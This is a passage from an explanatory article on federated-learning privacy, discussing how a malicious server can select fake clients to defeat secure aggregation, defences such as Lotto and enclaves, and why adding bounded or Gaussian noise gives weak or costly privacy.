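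The attack works if more than 512 of the selected clients are fake, and a key directory alone cannot prevent that. Even if most registered devices are honest, a server that picks the participants can choose mostly fake ones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* therefore notes that clients have to trust the server to select participants fairly, as well as to pass on keys honestly.

*Lotto* (2024) addresses this problem by securing the selection of participants. If 10% of registered devices were fake and nobody could influence the draw, a round of 1,024 would contain about 102 fake clients, far below the limit. But this protection still depends on making it hard to register millions of fake devices.

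Using an enclave doesn't remove the need to limit the number of fake clients. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) combines an enclave with randomly chosen clients who audit the server, but it still needs this limit because the auditors cannot tell fake clients from honest ones.

Gilbert's worry about bribed or impersonated third parties applies to key directories too, but a directory needs less trust than a key dealer or a seed helper. It stores only public keys, so someone who breaks into it after a round cannot use them to unmask old updates.

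### Adding noise

Gilbert proposes replacing secure aggregation with noise. Each client adds a random number between −α and α to every model parameter and sends the result without a mask. The noise mostly cancels in the average. Clients need no keys, shares or wider numbers, so the expansion factor would be close to 1.

In tests with an image classifier, the right amount of noise made each client's model useless on its own but left the average accurate, even with only ten clients. With α = 0.05, a known attack failed to reconstruct a training image after 1,000 attempts to refine the reconstruction.

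Failure to reconstruct an image is weak evidence of privacy, however. Suppose the server wants to tell apart two possible models that differ by only 0.0001 in each parameter. Noise with α = 0.05 covers a range of 0.1, so each noisy parameter has a 0.1% chance of taking a value that only one of the two models could produce. With 2^20 parameters, this happens about a thousand times, and once is enough to identify the model with certainty.

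Noise that follows a bell curve has no such edges and can provide differential privacy, but hiding one client takes a lot of it. If no update is longer than c, two possible updates can be up to 2c apart. To reduce Δ to 1, the noise in each entry of the sum needs a standard deviation of 2c. After the server divides by 1,024 clients, the noise vector in the example round is about 2c long, at least twice the length of the average update. Training can partly average out this noise over many rounds, but each additional round weakens privacy somewhat.

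Larger groups reduce this loss of accuracy. With 4,096 clients, the same protection adds a quarter as much noise to the average. But the expansion factor also rises, from 1.73 to 2.19 with SecAgg, or from about 1.64 to 1.77 with SecAgg+.

Fake clients can leave out their share of the noise. Pasquini and colleagues also point out that if the server uses inconsistent models to suppress everyone else's updates, it can attribute whatever it can still read through the noise to Alice.
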